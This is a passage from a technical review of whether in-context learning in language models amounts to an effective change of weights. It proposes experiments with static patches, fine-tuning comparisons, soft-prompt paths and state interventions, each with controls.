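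All these changes happened during training, so they do not show that a finished model switches mechanism from one prompt to the next. Even so, a large language model could well contain both mechanisms. According to Gibson and colleagues, no one has yet found a circuit in large language models that forms and uses task vectors.

### Different predictions and identical ones

The descriptions disagree most clearly about unfamiliar information. If a context only changes the probabilities of known tasks, two contexts that lead to the same belief must lead to the same answers. Two different lists of French word pairs that led to the same belief would have to give the same answer to "Which word came first in the list?" A random password is an even clearer case. We could treat each possible password as a separate task, but the belief would then have to contain the password itself, and the description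 would explain no more than saying that the model has read it. An induction head can copy the password without any such belief.

They can also differ on whether the order of the examples matters. If the examples are independent given the task, Bayes' rule multiplies the same factors in any order, so the belief stays the same. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reordering the examples changed LLaMA-7B's answers, which rules out this simple form of the belief description for that model. But a Bayesian learner that expects the topic of a text to drift would give recent examples more influence, so order would matter. The all-queries claim is compatible with order effects.

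In other cases, we cannot tell from the outputs which description is right. Gibson and colleagues found that a task recognition head can also learn to count. If its vector has about 100 entries, enough to hold the whole table of probabilities, and it is trained on enough chains, it predicts new chains as well as an induction head does, so the predictions alone do not reveal which circuit produced them.

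*A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) says that the usual experiments that insert task and function vectors do not, by themselves, distinguish a fixed direction that stands for a task from an operation that depends on the input. If an inserted vector makes a model give antonyms, the vector may be a label that later layers look up, or it may carry part of the computation. In either case, adding the same vector at every token would be a change of bias.

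## Experiments that would decide between the versions

A prompt, a static patch, an inserted vector and a fine-tuned copy can all lead to the same answers on ordinary queries, so experiments must use cases where the versions of the claim predict different results. The per-query claim needs no test, because a token patch exists for almost any model, trained or untrained. The other four claims can fail, and researchers have run parts of the tests for three of them: the all-queries, training and mechanism claims. The full designs for those tests, with all their controls, are still proposals, as is the whole test of the continuity claim.

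### Measuring agreement

Checking whether two models choose the same next token is a coarse test. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 51% and "no" 49%, and the other gives them 99% and 1%, both choose "yes" although their predictions are far apart. Goldwaser and colleagues also measured the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, p') = \tfrac12 \sum_k \lvert p_k - p'_k \rvert ,$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for predictions that have no token in common. In the example it is 0.48.

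Let $E$ be the average distance between the patched and the prompted model over a set of queries, and let $E_0$ be the same average for the original model without the context. The patch recovers the share $R = 1 - E/E_0$ of the context's effect. If $E_0$ is 0.40 and $E$ is 0.10, the patch recovers 75%. On unrelated queries, the context may change the predictions by only 0.02, so a patch with an error of 0.05 is worse than no patch. Unrelated queries therefore need a separate score.

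Accuracy cannot replace these measures. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had large language models edit the weights of smaller ones so that these could do a task without examples in the prompt. The editing models received 16 examples and could not use gradients. In Llama-3.2-1B, the edits for two arithmetic tasks scored 100%, while the prompted model scored 83.4% and 80.6%. The edited models must therefore have disagreed with the prompted one on at least 16% of the queries, so these edits are not effective weights for the prompt. The edit for adding seven also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 12.9 to 270. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing.)

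### One patch on new queries

To test the all-queries claim, researchers would first specify the set of queries and the permitted error, for example an average distance of 0.05. They would then fit a static patch to increasingly large samples of queries and measure its error on new queries of the same kind, queries with other wordings or purposes, and unrelated queries. If the claim is true, the error should fall below the limit in all three groups. An error that levels off above the limit would count against the claim only if a stronger method, such as context distillation with all the weights, also failed.

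The test needs enough queries to reveal rare failures. If a patch fails on one query in a hundred, a sample of 20 queries will probably contain no failures, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

The patch must be tested on queries that were not used to make it. In one experiment by Skianis and Likas, the editing model saw the test inputs without their answers and supplied the answers from its own knowledge. The edited models scored 100% on these inputs, but on 30 other inputs they scored 7% for antonyms, 17% for capitals and 0% for French translations.

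Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, ran a partial version of the test with long contexts. They discarded most of the key-value cache and fitted a patch to make up for the loss, using only queries built from the context. With 20% of the cache left, perplexity on those queries was 1.00, the lowest possible value, with or without a patch. Perplexity on real questions about the text varied much more:

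| Cache and patch | Perplexity on test questions |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 8.79 |
| 20% of the cache, no patch | 18.16 |
| 20%, patch fitted while repeating the context | 12.24 |
| 20%, patch fitted to the model's answers to general instructions | 17.01 |

On a logarithmic scale, the better patch closed 54% of the gap and the other closed 9%. Shrinking the cache step by step to nothing would make this experiment test the all-queries claim.

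### Adding random facts

Researchers could use random facts to measure how much a patch can hold. The context could list $n$ invented codes, such as "the code for lorn is 7", each with 16 possible values, so that each fact carries four bits. Researchers would double $n$ repeatedly and plot the error against $n$ for patches of several fixed sizes.

The experiments should hold out wordings and kinds of question, not facts. A query about one word's random code contains no information about another's, so a patch to the weights fitted to half of the codes could not supply the rest. Every fact therefore has to appear in some form in the fitting queries. The test queries could then ask for the code in a new way, ask which word has the code 7, or ask which of two codes is larger.

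The counting limit predicts that each patch eventually fails and that larger patches fail later. If patches of all sizes fail at the same $n$, well below the limit, the obstacle is the fitting method or retrieval rather than storage. Mazzawi and colleagues ran part of this test with dictionaries of up to 32 entries. But for 16 or more entries they kept only the 40 principal components of the fitted matrices, so the larger dictionaries used a different kind of patch from the smaller ones.

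The number of facts in the context can overstate what a patch needs to store, because the prompted model may not retrieve them all. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove a lower bound that allows for this. If fixed weights come within $\varepsilon$ bits of the predictions made in context, they must store at least

$$I(\hat Y; D) - \varepsilon$$

bits, where $I(\hat Y; D)$ is the information that the model's in-context outputs $\hat Y$ carry about the data $D$. They checked the bound on GPT-2 with 4,096 possible tables of facts. Picking one of 4,096 equally likely tables takes 12 bits, but GPT-2's outputs carried only 5.14. A patch could therefore match GPT-2 without storing the whole table. Plotting the error against the information in the prompted model's outputs would make models with different retrieval skills comparable.

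### Controls for a static patch

A random patch of equal norm shows whether any change of that size would have a similar effect. Skianis and Likas compared how an edit and the examples each shift the running sum. The average cosine between the two shifts was 0.70 for edits by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 0.04 for random edits with the same norm and the same number of changed entries in each tensor. Researchers should also try random patches that change the activations by the same amount, because a large random matrix can still have little effect on typical inputs.

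An untrained model is another control. If a static patch recovers as large a share of the context's effect there as in the trained model, the fit reflects the architecture and does not help explain in-context learning.

Researchers could test whether a patch captures the content of the context or mainly its form by fitting a second patch to a shuffled list, in which each word has another word's code. If this second patch matches the model with the correct list almost as well as the patch fitted to the correct list does, both have mainly captured the format of the answers.

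The effect of format can be large. Chlon and Huang prove that a context with no information about the query can still save up to

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_Q \,\Vert\, p_0) = \sum_y P_Q(y)\log_2 \frac{P_Q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

bits per query on average, where $P_Q$ gives the true frequencies of the answers and $p_0$ the model's probabilities without context. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common, and the model without context gives each of them 5%. Learning the format can then save 3.3 bits per answer, and knowing the right answer saves only one more. A shuffled context should therefore keep much of the improvement. *Contrast Matters* (2026) uses a related measure of how much a model relies on its weights, namely the similarity between its predictions with a random context and with none.

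### Two contexts joined

If patches stored contexts as separate entries, the patch for two joined contexts would equal the sum of the patches for each context. The all-queries claim does not require this, because the joined context may have a patch that is not that sum. This additional property, composition, would make weight changes much more useful.

The test needs a patch for each of two contexts and a patch for the two joined in each order. Researchers would compare the sum of the separate patches with each joined patch on new queries about both contexts. The sum is the same in either order, but the prompted model's answers may differ. If its predictions for the two orders are a distance $d$ apart, the triangle inequality implies that the predictions of the model with the summed patch are at least $d/2$ from one of them. For example, if the prompted model's probability of "yes" is 90%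 in one order and 60% in the other, the probability from the summed patch is off by at least 15 percentage points for at least one order.

Dherin and colleagues derive a product formula that shows where the sum goes wrong. Removing context tokens one at a time multiplies the original matrix by one factor per token. With one factor for each of two contexts, this gives

$$W_0(I + A)(I + B) = W_0(I + A + B + AB).$$

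The sum leaves out the term $AB$, which would be $BA$ in the reverse order. If each factor changes a vector by at most 10%, the missing term changes it by at most 1%. In the formula, the factors also depend on the query and on the tokens that follow, so reversing the contexts changes $A$ and $B$ themselves.

The experiment needs a control: a patch fitted directly to the joined context. If that patch also fails, the summed patches may have failed for reasons unrelated to composition. Fitting two patches to the same context with different queries would show how much patches vary because of the fitting alone.

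Skianis and Likas found that two edits written for separate tasks rarely worked together, while edits written for both tasks at once matched joint fine-tuning. Their edits often add an MLP unit that responds to the format of the prompt. The largest such units had a median activation of 6.1 on their own task and 4.0 on the other tasks, so two of them would usually interfere. One could test this explanation by fitting the second edit with the first already in place, or by subtracting an edit for the format before adding the two.

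### A path of soft prompts

To test the continuity claim, researchers can move gradually between two prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "Translate into French" and "Translate into German". If $P_0$ and $P_1$ are their lists of embedding vectors, the path is

$$P(s) = (1-s)P_0 + sP_1, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1 .$$

At each of many points, experimenters would record the model's predictions for a fixed set of queries and look for effective weights that reproduce them to within an error $\varepsilon$. They should choose the weights for the whole path together to minimize the largest step, because the best choice for one step may make a later step unnecessarily large.

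For a small step, let $\Delta y$ be the change in all the outputs and let the Jacobian $J$ be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights. The weight change $\Delta\theta$ must satisfy $J\,\Delta\theta \approx \Delta y$, and the smallest solution is $\Delta\theta = J^{+}\Delta y$, where $J^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $J$. In the earlier tanh network with $a$ near zero, $J^{+}$ has very large entries, so even the smallest solution can be large.

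*Activation Flow* (2026) uses similar mathematics for a simpler change. It makes the output scores for several items follow a path by adding the same vector to each item's running sum. Many vectors can give the same scores, so the method needs a rule for choosing one. A continuity test with too few queries would have a similar weakness, because many weight changes could fit those queries, and the smallest could be small but wrong for other queries. The test therefore has to use new queries to check the weights at every point.

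Wherever the weights change sharply, researchers would keep halving the step, down to the limit of rounding errors, to tell a steep change from a jump. The permitted error also matters. In the tanh network, the weight $b$ had to move from 2 to 1 while the context variable $t$ passed through zero:

| Permitted error | Fastest change of $b$ per unit of $t$, one hidden unit | Fastest change of any weight, two hidden units |
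|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 150 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 1,500 | 1 |

With one hidden unit, the required speed grows without limit as the error $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In a language model, a speed that levels off would support the continuity claim, and a speed that keeps rising in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ would count against it.

A failed search can look like a jump, so researchers should also run the search on two control models where the answer is known. It must find the jump in the small tanh network and a continuous path in a linear-attention model with the extra bias matrices of Chen and colleagues. Researchers should also follow the path in both directions, start from several sets of weights, and treat weights that differ only in the order of hidden units as the same. A model without routing is a better first choice than a mixture-of-experts model, because routing would add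 jumps in the output itself.

### Fine-tuning to equal loss

To test the training claim, researchers would choose the algorithm, the loss and the trainable weights in advance. They would then fine-tune a copy of the model on the examples in the context, stopping when its loss on a separate set of queries equals the prompted model's. If the copy never reaches that loss, the claim fails for that algorithm.

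Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" half the time. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and another gives it 30%, their expected loss is the same, but their predictions are 40 percentage points apart. The next step is therefore to compare the outputs of the prompted and fine-tuned models on new inputs, including those that the prompted model gets wrong and those that reverse the direction of a fact. If the training claim is right, the two models should differ no more than two copies fine-tuned on the same examples with different random seeds. A clearly larger difference would be evidence against the claim.

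Skianis and Likas ran several of these comparisons, though without matching the loss. Their fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted model on 81–83% of test items. Much of this agreement would occur even if the models' errors were unrelated. The prompted model was right on about 89% of items and the fine-tuned ones on 86–88%, so both would be right on about 78% by chance. Where the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its wrong answer only 13–18% of the time. The edits made without gradients repeated it 12–20% of the time and agreed with the prompted model about as often overall. This level of agreement therefore cannot show that the prompt works like gradient descent.

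Another control is a copy fine-tuned on different examples of the same task. If it matches the prompted model as well as the copy trained on the prompt's examples does, the similarity comes from the task rather than the particular examples. Copies trained on shuffled answers would show how much of the similarity comes from the format.

Only if the outputs agree is it worth comparing the weights. Researchers can align reordered hidden units first. For an attention head without position encoding in its keys and query vectors, they can compare the products $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_O W_V$, in which equivalent changes to the two factors cancel out. For two changes $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ to an MLP matrix, a sensible distance is

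$$\sum_i \lVert (\Delta - \Delta')\,a_i \rVert^2 ,$$

where the vectors $a_i$ are the inputs that the matrix actually receives. Suppose one change is the row $(1, 0)$ and the other is $(1, 5)$. Their cosine is only 0.20. If the second entry of every input is close to zero, though, they have almost the same effect, and this distance is small. An ordinary cosine can also be too high, as in the earlier comparison of token patches with gradient steps, so the untrained and shuffled controls apply here as well.

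### Altering the state inside the model

The mechanism claim requires an internal state that works as a weight change. The token patch is a poor candidate. It contains the difference between attention outputs with and without the context, and Dherin and colleagues point out that the model does not compute this difference in a single forward pass. Better candidates are a key-value matrix, a task vector or the activations of the answers in the examples.

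Researchers would first write down which weight change the candidate state corresponds to. They would then alter the state in the prompted model and make the matching change to the weights of a model without the context. The mechanism claim predicts that both models change in the same way on many queries, including queries not used to find the state.

We can check the test on linear attention, where the answer is known. In the earlier example, the context's matrix was the row $(3,\ 5)$. Changing it to $(4,\ 5)$ should raise the output by 1 for the query vector $(1, 0)$, by 2 for $(2, 0)$ and by 0 for $(0, 1)$. If a softmax head attended to the same two context tokens, changing the first value from 3 to 4 would raise the output by about 0.73 for $(1, 0)$ and 0.88 for $(2, 0)$. Both heads' outputs change, but only the linear head's changes are those expected from a fixed matrix.

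If altering the state changes the answers to only a few queries, or if the answers stay the same when researchers remove the state, the context has another route to the output, and copying by attention is the obvious candidate. As controls, researchers need to test alterations of equal size in random directions and states from another context for the same task.

Researchers must also remove the state completely. Chlon and Huang explain that later entries in the key-value cache already contain information from earlier text, so blocking attention to a passage leaves traces of it. The model has to recompute every later entry without the passage. As a control, they recommend deleting a passage with the same form but irrelevant content. In a network that predicts the shape of objects, deleting 300 points that showed a local feature worsened predictions by 17.66 bits per query, while deleting 300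 matched points from elsewhere worsened them by 0.001.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) offers another possible measurement. It splits a weight matrix into rank-one components $u_c v_c^{\top}$ and estimates for each token how important each component is to the computation. With $g_c$ as this importance, the matrix acts on an input $x$ approximately as

$$\sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c .$$

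If a context turned the same components on or off for every query, it would in effect select a different weight matrix. Researchers could check this by forcing those components on or off without the context. If the selection changed from query to query, the context would correspond to a different weight matrix for each one.

Interventions are necessary even when a component looks easy to interpret. Skianis and Likas tested 47 edits by applying only the readable part of each. This part kept at least 90% of the edit's accuracy in 37 cases, but in 28 of those it was the entire edit. In five of the other ten cases, the edit contained a readable unit, but other changes produced the accuracy.

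### The tests side by side

| Test | Predicted result | Result against | Essential controls | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-queries: one patch on new queries | error below a stated limit on new, reworded and unrelated queries | error stays above the limit with larger samples and stronger fitting | untrained model, shuffled context, random patch of equal norm | run in part; full set of controls proposed |
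| All-queries: random facts | larger patches hold more facts, up to the counting limit | the patch fails on contexts that the prompted model can use | the prompted model's own error, new wordings, fixed patch sizes | run in part with up to 32 facts |
| Composition | the sum works as well as the patch for the joined context, in both orders | the joined patch works but the sum does not | repeated fits, patch for the format alone | combining separate edits run; comparison of both orders proposed |
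| Continuity | weight steps shrink with the path steps, and their speed levels off as the permitted error shrinks | a jump remains at every step size, or the speed keeps rising | networks with a known jump and a known continuous path | proposed |
| Training | prompted and fine-tuned models differ no more than two fine-tuned copies | clearly different outputs at equal loss | other examples, shuffled answers, untrained model | comparisons run; matching the loss first proposed |
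| Mechanism | altering the state has the same effect on many queries as the matching weight change | only some queries change as predicted, or the answers survive without the state | random alterations, states from other contexts, rebuilt cache | insertions run; comparison with a matching weight change proposed |
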